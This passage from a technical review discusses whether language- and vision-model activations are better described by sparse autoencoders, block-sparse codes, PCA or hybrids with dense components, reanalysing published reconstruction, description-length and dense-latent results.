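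Dalili and Mahdavi found a related problem in data with 128 features of one to eight dimensions, eight of them active at a time. They measured each block's effective rank, the number of directions needed for 90 per cent of its total squared gain. SASA had blocks of size 10, and those that matched one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1. A penalty on rank reduced this to 4.2, about four times the true dimension. For eight-dimensional features, the penalty reduced the average only from 8.1 to 7.9. A multidimensional block in a trained model can therefore come from one or several one-dimensional features.

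Whether the fit would reveal that the data is dense depends on the data's dimension. The Zoo's BSF has 256 blocks of size three, with four active at a time. If the data were an isotropic Gaussian cloud in all 128 dimensions, four random blocks would capture only 9 per cent of the variance, and even the best four would fit poorly enough to make a researcher suspicious. If the cloud had only 12 dimensions, four blocks could fit it perfectly. Training might then produce four blocks that are always on, which would correctly indicate a dense space. It might also produce many overlapping blocks, with different ones active on different inputs. The data would then look block-sparse to a researcher who checked only the reconstruction error and the number of active blocks.

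## Reconstruction and compression of real activations

The true blocks in real activations are unknown, so researchers cannot check learned blocks against them. They can instead compare descriptions by how accurately each one reconstructs the activations and how many bits it uses.

### PCA and sparse autoencoders with 64 coefficients

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares fixed PCA, adaptive PCA and SAEs on nine language models, with 64 coefficients for each method in addition to the first principal component (PC1). The activations come from the middle layer of each model, and each SAE has four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The three middle columns of the table give the percentage of the variance outside PC1 that each method leaves unexplained. The last two columns are calculated from the published settings and results.

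| Model | $d$ | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Bits to name the active latents | Fewest PCA components that could match the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 54.5 | 36.2 | 14.1 | 444 | 121 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 33.6 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 407 | 86 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 15.1 | 444 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 22.9 | 536 | 146 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 74.5 | 63.9 | 28.2 | 600 | 181 |
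| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 24.7 | 600 | 157 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 587 | 108 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 52.3 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 547 | 107 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 21.0 | 587 | 106 |

Evaluating on training activations could favour the SAE, which has far more parameters than a 64-component PCA, but the effect seems small. On unseen text, the SAE leaves 14.1 per cent unexplained on GPT-2, 25.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and 33.0 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over three to five seeds.

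A bigger problem is that the sparse code must also record which latents are active, which fixed PCA doesn't have to do. For 64 of 3,072 latents on GPT-2, this takes $\log_2\binom{3072}{64} \approx 444$ bits. Adaptive PCA, which chooses 64 of 767 components, takes 313 bits. At 7 bits per coefficient, 444 bits could encode 63 more coefficients, so a fair comparison on GPT-2 would give fixed PCA about 127 components instead of 64.

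The comparison doesn't include a 127-component PCA, but the 64-component result limits how good it could be. PCA sorts its components by variance, so no later component can explain more than the average of the first 64. If $u$ is the unexplained share, PCA therefore needs at least

$$r \ge 64 \cdot \frac{1 - u_{\text{SAE}}}{1 - u_{\text{PCA}}}$$

components to match the SAE. This gives 121 for GPT-2, just below the 127 that the same bits would buy, so the published figures do not strictly rule out a tie. A tie would require components 65 to 121 to explain as much variance each as the first 64 do on average, which is unlikely because the variances normally keep falling.

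By this bound, the SAE compresses better than PCA on three models. With as many bits as the SAE, PCA could encode 140 components on Pythia-1.4B, 149 on Pythia-6.9B and 149 on Llama-3.1-8B, but it would need at least 146, 181 and 157 to match the SAE's reconstruction error. These figures exclude the bits needed to store the SAE's dictionary. At 16 bits per number, the Llama SAE's dictionary adds 215 bits per activation if spread over the five million training activations, and about one bit if spread over a billion. With the extra 215 bits, PCA could encode about 180 components, and the bound would no longer settle the comparison for Llama.

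In a separate experiment on GPT-2, doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained share from 14.9 to 13.1 per cent (medians over ten seeds). This adds about 65 bits per activation for selection and 8 for the larger dictionary, whose bits are again spread over five million activations. Doubling the number of *active* latents to 128 lowered the share to 11.3 per cent but adds about 770 bits. Near these settings, a wider dictionary reduces the error at least five times as much per bit as more active latents do. There would be little reason to expect this if GPT-2's activations were a dense Gaussian cloud.

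### Massive activations

The comparison sets PC1 aside because of *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few of the $d$ numbers on a few tokens. They arise in early layers and help create *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In the middle layers of the models tested, PC1 accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

Any measure based on total variance then mostly reflects one direction. If PC1 carries a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total unexplained share is

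$$u_{\text{total}} = w_1 u_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,u_{\text{content}},$$

where the content is everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. On Qwen-2.5-7B, $1 - w_1$ is about 0.0011 and the SAE leaves 33 per cent of the content unexplained, yet it explains 99.96 per cent of the total variance.

The same effect could make a dense model look far better than it is. A PCA with one component (PC1) explains 97 per cent of the total variance on GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B, but most of the variance along PC1 comes from very few tokens. Only 1.4 per cent of GPT-2's tokens have unusually large activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position of each text reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. A direction with huge activations on rare tokens and small ones elsewhere behaves more like a sparse feature than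 a dense coordinate, even though PCA ranks it first. On Qwen, however, PC1 keeps 99.7 per cent of its variance without the first position.

Training produces this direction. In Pythia-160M, PC1 carries 92 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, compared with about 4 per cent in copies with random weights. In the trained model, its share is only 5 per cent at the word embeddings and 6 per cent after the final normalisation.

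Replacing GPT-2's PC1 coordinate with its overall mean raised the prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats per token. Replacing it with the mean for the same position in the text left the loss at 3.93, so almost all the useful information in the coordinate is about position. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the same two replacements raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and 4.44 respectively, so the coordinate there also carries useful information beyond position.

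Researchers often judge the importance of SAE latents by how much the loss rises when they set each one to zero. The main finding of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is that, on GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents ranked highest this way had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

This happens because a sparse code can represent one direction in many ways. For example, two unit decoder directions at 60 degrees to PC1, on opposite sides of it, sum to exactly the PC1 direction because their perpendicular components cancel. If both latents have the value $a$, they reconstruct a signal of size $a$ along PC1 without error. The pair can lie in any plane that contains PC1, and training runs with different seeds produce different combinations. Setting one latent to zero breaks the cancellation and leaves an error as large as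 the original signal, which makes the latent look important.

A small penalty on the size of the latent values favours a single latent along PC1 over such combinations. It raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred in another run from 6 to 95 per cent, while changing sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1 per cent. Differences in these latents between seeds are therefore not evidence against sparse structure in the rest of the activation. Across the whole dictionary, though, 44 to 68 per cent of latents recur whether or not PC1 is removed, so massive activations explain only part of the instability.

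The other remedy is to subtract PC1, train the SAE on the remainder and add PC1 back afterwards, which gives the hybrid model with one dense coordinate. The hybrid gains little on most models but a lot on Qwen-2.5-7B. When both versions had 64 coefficients in total, it reduced the unexplained content from 14.1 to 13.8 per cent on GPT-2 and from 32.3 to 20.2 per cent on Qwen. Even on normal tokens, the ordinary Qwen SAE had about 27 active latents partly aligned with PC1, which left few for everything else.

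Extreme activations affect published SAEs to different degrees. The median ratio of content error to total error is 2.1 for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and about 99 for Qwen Scope on unfiltered activations. It is close to 1 for Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, evaluated under their own normalisation. A published figure for variance explained is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers handled extreme activations.

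### From coefficients to bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues put numbers on description length for SAEs in 2024. With $k$ of $G$ latents active and $B$ bits per value, the code for one activation takes at most about

$$k\,(B + \log_2 G)$$

bits. An open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has about 65 of 25,000 latents active. At 7 bits per value, that comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes $7 \times 768 = 5{,}376$ bits.

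Raw activations are a weak dense rival, because the SAE is allowed to make errors and the raw code is not. The SAE explains 93 per cent of the variance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves call the comparison slightly unfair. Information theory gives a rough idea of how unfair. For a given total variance, the hardest data to compress are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. At a 7 per cent error, an ideal code for such data needs

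$$\frac{768}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.07} \approx 1{,}473$$

bits. An ideal dense code for any real activations with this error needs no more than that, so allowing both codes the same error removes almost the whole gap. (The SAE's figure also has some slack. The order in which the active latents are named doesn't matter, which saves another 302 bits.)

PCA would do even better, because the variances in GPT-2 are far from equal. At layer 6, the first principal component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. If layer 8 is similar and the SAE's 93 per cent refers to total variance, a dense code with one coordinate would be more accurate than the SAE. The calculation therefore shows that the SAE's code is shorter than the raw numbers, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-2's activations are sparse or dense.

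Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme sparse code, with a separate dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report that it takes 13,993 bits, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Naming one of $50{,}257^{128}$ entries takes 1,999 bits, and their formula adds 7 for the value, giving 2,006. The published figure is instead 1,999 multiplied by 7. The corrected figure is well below the number of bits needed for the raw activations, so the code looks absurd only when the bits needed to describe its dictionary are included, and the per-token formula omits them.

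Description length is a better guide than the number of active latents. Suppose two independent properties, A and B, are each present in 10 per cent of activations. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version averages 0.19 active latents instead of 0.20, so it is better by a sparsity criterion. But if each latent is coded separately, signalling which ones are on takes 0.954 bits with three latents and 0.938 with two, so the simpler dictionary is better by description length. If A and B usually occur together, the third latent can shorten the description.

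In their experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, all the SAEs had the same reconstruction error. Those with many active latents learned small fragments or patterns like those from PCA, and those with very few learned whole digits. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, which learned pen strokes that several digits share. The data were pixels, not network activations, but the experiment shows that the criterion can penalise a code for being too dense or too sparse. Ayonrinde and colleagues also mention group-sparse autoencoders, whose subspaces switch on as a unit, as a possible way to save more bits.

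### Description length for blocks in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues tested that idea on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They used the activations of image patches in the final layer of its ViT-B version, which has 768 dimensions, and estimated the bits per activation as

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + \sum_g p_g\sum_{j=1}^{b}\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big) + \sum_a \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\Big) + \frac{Gb(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N.$$

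The terms are, in order, those for selection, values, residual and dictionary from the general formula for description length. $p_g$ is how often block $g$ is active, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ are the variances of its code when the block is active, $\lambda_a$ are the variances of the remaining error along its principal axes, and $\delta$ is roughly the error allowed per axis.

To choose the accuracy, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to fixed linear probes. Classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) barely suffered until 20 per cent of the variance was lost. Depth estimation was more sensitive, keeping 95 per cent of its performance only up to a loss of about 10 per cent. The main results use the 20 per cent level. This is a sensible way to set a minimum accuracy, but the same loss of variance may do different damage in a sparse model, which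 can leave out a rare concept completely, whereas rounding spreads small errors over all activations.

The experiment covered 288 models, 96 for each of three designs, with $b$ from 1 to 32, $G$ from 4,096 to 32,768 and $k$ from 8 to 64, excluding combinations with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active coordinates. In the design with orthonormal blocks and a tied encoder, the description was shortest with $b$ between 2 and 4, and the best block size was smaller in wider dictionaries. In the untied design, which is closest to a standard SAE, the best $b$ was between 1 and 3. That range includes $b = 1$, which is the SAE itself, so blocks don't clearly beat the SAE in every setting of that design. The third design, which selects blocks by a threshold, tolerated the largest blocks but left more error to correct.

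Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular value of $b$. The difference between the designs may also reflect the quality of the SAE in each. Tying the encoder to the decoder restricts an SAE with single directions, and blocks look better when compared with a weaker SAE.

### Where the saving comes from

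Fel and colleagues describe the first term, the number of bits needed to identify the active units, as the most important. With SASA's settings on GPT-2, identifying 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes 179 bits, whereas identifying 120 active latents takes 1,089 bits if the same 24,576 directions are treated as separate latents. The 179 bits are the $20 \times 12 = 240$ needed to name the blocks in order, minus $\log_2 20! \approx 61$ because the order doesn't matter.

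An SAE need not use 120 latents, though. At 7 bits per value, the 20 blocks take $179 + 120 \times 7 = 1{,}019$ bits. With the same number of bits, an SAE with these directions can have about 60 latents active, or about three per concept. The SAE therefore gives the shorter description only if it can describe a typical six-dimensional block to the required accuracy with fewer than three latents.

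The DINOv3 comparison does not test this tradeoff, because each curve varies $b$ while $G$ and $k$ stay fixed. Identifying the active units therefore takes the same number of bits for the SAE as for the block models. With $G = 32{,}768$ and $k = 64$, it takes 664 bits for every $b$. The curves show that sending two to four coordinates per active unit saves more bits in correcting the reconstruction than it adds, which is evidence that the units are more than one-dimensional. But the SAEs in the grid never have more than 64 active coordinates, while the block models have up to 384. An SAE with as many directions and active coordinates as the best block model would be a stronger baseline, although it would need many more bits to identify its active units.

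For $N = 10^7$ activations and 32,768 blocks, the dictionary term is about 29 bits per activation for $b = 1$ and 87 for $b = 3$. If the total differs little between block sizes, the choice of $N$ alone could change which block size is best.

### The missing dense code

None of the 288 models is a PCA code, which is surprising because the existing formula already covers this case. Without any blocks, the remaining error is the activation itself, so the third term becomes the number of bits needed to send the activation in its own principal components. Comparing the block models with that number would show whether the blocks save any bits over the dense description.

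The dense code could be competitive at this accuracy. By the same argument as for GPT-2, an ideal code for 768 dimensions with a 20 per cent error needs at most $384 \log_2 5 \approx 892$ bits, and fewer if the variances are unequal. Identifying the active blocks alone takes between 81 bits (8 of 4,096) and 664 bits (64 of 32,768). In the widest and least sparse models, this leaves about 228 bits for the coordinates, the correction and the dictionary before the block code's total exceeds the dense maximum.

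The correction term also makes the comparison harder to interpret because it gives each axis of the remaining error its own variance. This makes every model in the grid, including the SAEs, a hybrid.

The term also uses a smooth formula instead of the exact one, which drops to zero when the error on an axis is small enough. Fel and colleagues chose the smooth formula because it makes the preferred $b$ more stable as the accuracy changes. It matches the exact formula when $\lambda_a$ is much larger than $\delta$. When $\lambda_a = \delta$, the exact formula gives zero and the smooth one gives half a bit per axis, or 384 bits over 768 axes. A model that already meets the target can therefore lower its total by reconstructing more accurately, which may favour larger blocks. Repeating the analysis with the exact formula would show how much this matters.

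### Are concepts three-dimensional?

A model with large blocks may leave many of their dimensions unused. Fel and colleagues measured this with the *stable rank*, usually defined as the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It is 1 if a block uses a single direction and $b$ if it uses all $b$ dimensions equally. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, and they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional on average.

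Their other measurements make this conclusion doubtful. They also computed the *effective rank*, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, which gives more weight to the weaker directions than the stable rank does. At $b = 16$, it was 60 to 66 per cent of the block size for two of the three designs, or about ten dimensions. It was close to three (17 per cent of 16) only for the threshold design. The stable rank is a lower bound on the number of dimensions in use, and it can be low because one direction is much stronger than the rest.

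The appendix adds to the uncertainty by applying the stable rank formula, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2/\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$, to the *covariance* of the codes rather than to the codes themselves. This squares the variances first, so the result is smaller than the usual stable rank unless all the directions in use have equal variance.

In their companion post, Fel and colleagues say that most concepts are two- to four-dimensional, and describe this estimate as an average over 32,000 concepts in DINOv3. But in the paper's grid, dictionaries with 32,768 blocks had at most four dimensions per block, so no block's stable rank could have exceeded four. Blocks of 16 dimensions appeared only in dictionaries with 4,096 or 8,192 blocks. The average may combine several models, but the number of concepts alone doesn't make it more reliable.

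A block also may not correspond to one concept. In the synthetic experiments, some blocks combined several unrelated one-dimensional features, which raises the rank, and others covered only part of a feature, which lowers it. A block of 16 dimensions may also have a low stable rank because the activations as a whole vary much more in some directions than in others. Training blocks on Gaussian data with DINOv3's covariance would show what stable rank to expect without any concepts.

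### The curve block in InceptionV1

One better-understood block comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves at a different orientation, and later found SAE latents that respond to the orientations in between. Fel and colleagues trained a block model with $b = 16$ and found one block that responds to curves at every orientation.

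They then showed the network artificial curves rotated through 360 degrees and split the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic goes around a circle once per full turn of the curve, the second twice and the third three times. Each spans a plane, so three harmonics occupy six dimensions.

| Harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response, % of variance | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
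| Block's response, % of variance | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control with one harmonic and noise, % of variance | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For the control, they kept only the first harmonic of the input, replaced the rest with noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The higher harmonics almost disappeared, so neither the noise nor the block model creates them.

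This block shows that a single number is a poor summary of dimension. If each harmonic's variance is split evenly between the two directions of its plane, the largest variance in any direction is 29.5 per cent of the total and the stable rank is about 3.4. The stable rank of the covariance matrix is 2.3. If the remaining 3.6 per cent of the variance lies in a fifth harmonic, the effective rank is 6.5. Yet the block uses at least eight dimensions, and only one quantity varies, the orientation of the curve.

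Under the same assumption, a three-dimensional block would capture only 68 per cent of this response, and a six-dimensional block would capture 89 per cent. Three-dimensional blocks give the shortest description of DINOv3's activations, so the block size that best compresses the activations as a whole may be too small for some concepts.

The harmonics would also appear if InceptionV1 had only separate curve detectors with the same narrow response, evenly spaced around the circle. The principal components of their joint activity would be harmonics because a narrow peak is a sum of many harmonics. Fel and colleagues regard the neurons and SAE latents as fragments of one continuous representation, and the block is the more compact summary. But the harmonics don't show whether later layers use the whole block or the individual detectors.

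### From vision to language

Fel and colleagues do not expect these results to carry over directly to language, because they suspect that block sparsity would be the wrong assumption for language and video, just as single directions are the wrong assumption for a sum of curved shapes. They expect other units to fit better where representations are hierarchical, overlap or change over time. For example, the topic of a text persists over many tokens, but a block model encodes each token separately and has to select the same block again each time.

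The group with the most favourable results for blocks suspects this but has not measured it. Their description-length analysis covers one layer of one vision model, and they suggest that the model's concepts may be low-dimensional because its tasks are spatial. Language offers no similar reason to expect three dimensions. SASA's weaker reconstruction on GPT-2 is consistent with their doubts, although its training could also explain the result.

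SASA's settings on GPT-2 require 1,019 bits per token at 7 bits per value, not counting the dictionary. The same number of bits could encode about 145 PCA components in addition to PC1. The ordinary SAE in the PCA comparison needs only $444 + 64 \times 7 = 892$ bits and leaves 14.1 per cent of the content unexplained. A block model with 20 active blocks would have to leave clearly less than that unexplained to compress GPT-2's activations better than the SAE.

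## Dense components that sparse codes leave behind

SAEs trained on language models learn some latents that are active on a third of all tokens, even though such dense latents take up a lot of the SAE's limited number of activations. If these latents correspond to something in the network, and don't only reflect the way SAEs train, they support the hybrid view, in which a network's state has an always-on dense part plus sparse blocks.

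### Pairs of opposite latents

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set with 16,384 latents per layer for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Its figures for the last layer imply about 105 dense latents, or 0.6 per cent of that layer's total.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. For latent $i$ with encoder weights $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the score

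$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

is close to 1 if some other latent is nearly its opposite in both respects. (Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the SAEs contained no such pairs.) Most latents that are active on more than 30 per cent of tokens score above 0.9. A differently trained SAE on GPT-2 shows the same trend.

These pairs arise because latent values cannot be negative, so a coordinate that takes both signs needs one latent for each. Suppose the coordinate follows a standard normal distribution, and each latent switches on when the coordinate is more than 0.52 from zero on its side. Each latent is then active on 30 per cent of tokens, although the coordinate is never exactly zero. With a threshold of 1.28, each is active on only 10 per cent. A latent's activation frequency can therefore understate the density of the underlying coordinate.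 Pairing alone doesn't show density, though, because a sparse feature that takes both signs would also produce a pair.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

To find out whether dense latents come from the data or from training, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer and identified the subspace of its dense latents. They zeroed the part of every activation in that subspace and trained a new SAE on the rest. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, and the researchers describe the number as virtually none.

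If SAE training always produced a few dense latents to absorb leftover error, new ones should have formed in the remaining dimensions, which also have leftover error. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either. Their number stayed constant after about the first 100,000 steps.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* raises the possibility that some dense latents are noisy sums of many sparse features. The retraining test is weaker evidence against this possibility, because removing the subspace would remove those sums too. Repeating the experiment on synthetic data with planted sparse features, no dense component and the same covariance as the real activations would show how many dense latents such sums produce.

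A comparison across layers adds evidence that dense latents are not an artefact of SAE training. The subspaces spanned by latents active on more than 20 per cent of tokens overlap strongly throughout layers 10 to 22, whereas subspaces spanned by randomly chosen ordinary latents are nearly orthogonal from one layer to the next. Each layer has its own SAE, so an artefact would have to recur in the same directions in separate training runs. A real component could easily persist across layers, because each layer adds its output to a running sum rather than replacing it.

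### What the dense latents respond to

The researchers sorted dense latents by six automatic tests.

| Type | Test | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 (in size) with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the input at all depths |
| Context binding | More than 75 per cent of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
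| Output entropy | More than 0.2 of the encoder weights' length lies in the ten directions with the least effect on the output scores | Last layers; about 40 per cent of dense latents in the final one |
| First letter | At least 90 of the 100 next tokens it most promotes or suppresses start with the same character | Final layer; 21 dense latents, about 20 per cent |
| Meaningful words | The token's being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts activity with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
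| First principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with that component | Usually one pair |

The entropy latents have the clearest reason to be dense, because they help set the model's confidence, which applies to every token, as does position in the text. Before the network computes its output scores, it divides the final activation by its length. A large component in a direction that doesn't directly affect the scores makes everything else smaller after this division, so the scores move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain. Removing one pair of these latents made Gemma 2 2B's predictions more certain, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers kept the divisor fixed.

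The first-letter latents, by contrast, look like common sparse features that happen to exceed the 10 per cent threshold. Their activation frequencies are mostly between 11 and 16 per cent, and promoting words that start with "M" is relevant only to some tokens. The meaningful-word latents also track a property that is either present or absent. So only some of the dense latents fit the description of a coordinate that is always in use.

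Context-binding latents are harder to classify. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers removed the pair's contribution during generation, added one of the two directions at twice its earlier strength, and used another language model to judge which passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven best pairs, the judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of continuations unclear when comparing them with passages from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when comparing them with passages from other texts.

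These latents may thus mark which of two topics is current, without having a fixed meaning. But passages from unrelated texts would make most continuations hard to classify even if the direction had a general meaning, so the gap overstates the evidence for this interpretation. If the interpretation is right, labels for individual dense latents are of limited use, because the same latent would represent different concepts in different texts.

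The labels are also hard to trust because a dense subspace has no preferred axes, so an SAE can represent it with latents that each mix several of the network's signals. For example, latents that track sentence position also tend to track paragraph position. The six tests together explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

### A dense bottleneck beside the SAE

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, trained a hybrid on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They placed a linear bottleneck with 24 coordinates beside an SAE, so that the reconstruction is

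$$\hat{x} = UVx + \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j,$$

where $V$ computes the 24 coordinates and $U$ maps them back to the activation's 2,304 dimensions. The bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 per cent. At matched sparsity, small sets of latents also predicted concepts better, and changing chosen latents had more targeted effects on concept probes. Both improvements held for two types of SAE.

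If the sparsity count excludes the bottleneck, the hybrid sends 24 more numbers per token than an ordinary SAE with the same count. At 7 bits each, they take 168 bits, enough to encode about 11 more active latents in an SAE that uses 64 of 16,384. An ordinary SAE with those extra active latents would be a fairer baseline.

The drop in dense latents could occur even if they were an artefact. If they only absorbed leftover error, 24 always-on units could absorb it instead. The better concept prediction is more informative because it suggests that the remaining latents separate concepts more cleanly once they no longer encode the dense part.

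Deng and colleagues then removed parts of the activation from the running network and measured the prediction loss.

| Removed part | Loss afterwards, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| What the bottleneck absorbs | 7.5 |
| Top 24 principal components | 2.8 |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the bottleneck | 2.9 |

A loss 7.5 times the original is probably worse than uniform guessing, which gives a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.5$ nats for Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The loss would exceed that level if it started above 1.7 nats, and the larger Qwen-2.5-7B started at 2.58 in the experiments on massive activations. The damaged network therefore probably assigns high probability to wrong tokens, which would be expected if the later layers received inputs unlike those in training. This shows that the later layers depend on the component being present,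 but not how much information about the text it carries, since replacing a large coordinate in GPT-2 with its average for each position did no harm. The same kind of replacement would be a better test here.

Removing the top 24 principal components does much less damage, which is also odd because Deng and colleagues find the two subspaces nearly identical. Two subspaces can be close on average but still differ in one very important direction. A bottleneck also need not be an orthogonal projection, so subtracting its output could change the activation more than projecting out the same subspace would.

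On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, removing the 24-dimensional absorbed part reduced the accuracy of classifying a question's topic from 98.7 per cent to chance, while removing 2,048 latents aligned with topics hardly changed it. If a classifier retrained after the removal also performs at chance, the topic is linearly readable only through those 24 dimensions. A classifier trained on the intact activations could fail just because the removal shifted its inputs.

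The absorbed part and the dense latents may not be the same thing. Deng and colleagues identify the absorbed part with the top principal components and a few outlier dimensions. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that, apart from the one pair, dense latents have little of their length in the top five components. These latents could lie in components 6 to 24. Measuring the angles between the dense latents and the bottleneck would settle this.

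### Why a sparsity penalty drops spread-out variation

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical reason why a sparse code might lose dense structure. Suppose that a language model's activation while it reasons through a problem is

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is a stable cue, such as the direction for the word "wait", and $g$ is Gaussian variation over $m$ other directions, with a total expected squared length of 1. The dictionary is ideal, since it contains $v_1$ and all $m$ other directions at right angles. The code minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values.

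With an orthogonal dictionary, each coordinate can be solved separately. The penalty moves the coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude was smaller than that. If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, and keeps 64 per cent of its squared length. The variation has the same total size, but each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{m}$.

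| Directions $m$ | Standard deviation of each coordinate | Squared length kept | Average number of coordinates in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 4.6 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% | 0.03 |

With 400 directions, the code almost always contains the cue and nothing else. The general theorem bounds the expected squared length kept by

$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b},$$

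where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The bound is loose (5.4 per cent for $m = 100$) but falls exponentially with $m$. A similar theorem covers SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents.

The loss occurs because the variation is dense, not merely because it is high-dimensional. If each activation instead used only 4 of the 400 directions, with values of plus or minus 0.5, the total squared length would still be 1, and the variance over many activations would still be the same in all 400 directions. Each active value would shrink from 0.5 to 0.3, so the code would keep 36 per cent of the squared length, 60,000 times as much as in the Gaussian case. An SAE that discards spread-out variation is therefore behaving as its assumptions require, but we still need to know whether the network's variation is really dense.

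Blocks can avoid the loss. If all 400 directions form one block and the penalty applies to the length of its code, the code shrinks from a length of about 1 to 0.8, the same as the cue. However, the group lasso usually multiplies the penalty by the square root of the group size, which would raise the amount subtracted from 0.2 to 4 and remove the block entirely. An always-on linear part has no such penalty, so it is the simpler choice for variation present on every token.

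### Searching for reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether SAE latents that seem to detect reasoning respond to cues instead. The experiments cover 22 combinations of model, layer and data set across six language models. For each combination, the researchers compared 1,000 excerpts of step-by-step solutions with 1,000 excerpts of ordinary text and chose the 100 latents whose activity differed most.

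They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became significantly more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and taking the largest effect across several ways of inserting tokens. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the share was 23 to 66 per cent in the 14 combinations with Gemma 3 models and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

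For latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, another language model searched for counterexamples over up to ten rounds. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated the latent, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the latent became almost inactive. It classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature, and labeled 236 of them confounds with high confidence. But the procedure was not shown to pass any reasoning latent known to be genuine, so the score of 0 out of 248 could mean that almost any latent would fail ten rounds of adversarial search.

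In a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B, adding each of the three top latents at twice its maximum activation either left accuracy on a mathematics competition unchanged at 26.7 per cent or lowered it, to 10 per cent in the worst case. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 20.2 or 13.6 per cent, depending on the latent. The last two figures are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably damaged the network's ability to answer at all.

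These findings agree with the theorem but do not test its main assumption. Worked solutions and web text differ in style, so comparing them would favour cue detectors even if the network represented reasoning with a few sparse features. The study also does not measure the spread-out variation that the SAE is supposed to lose. A direct test would look for this variation in the reconstruction error, for example by checking whether a probe can distinguish valid from invalid reasoning steps using the error but not using the latents.

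### The part that earlier tokens supply

Language adds another source of dense structure, because much of what an activation represents carries over from earlier tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SAE objective implicitly assumes that the codes at different positions are independent and have the same distribution. An SAE can still produce correlated codes when the activations are correlated, but training doesn't reward it for using the correlation.

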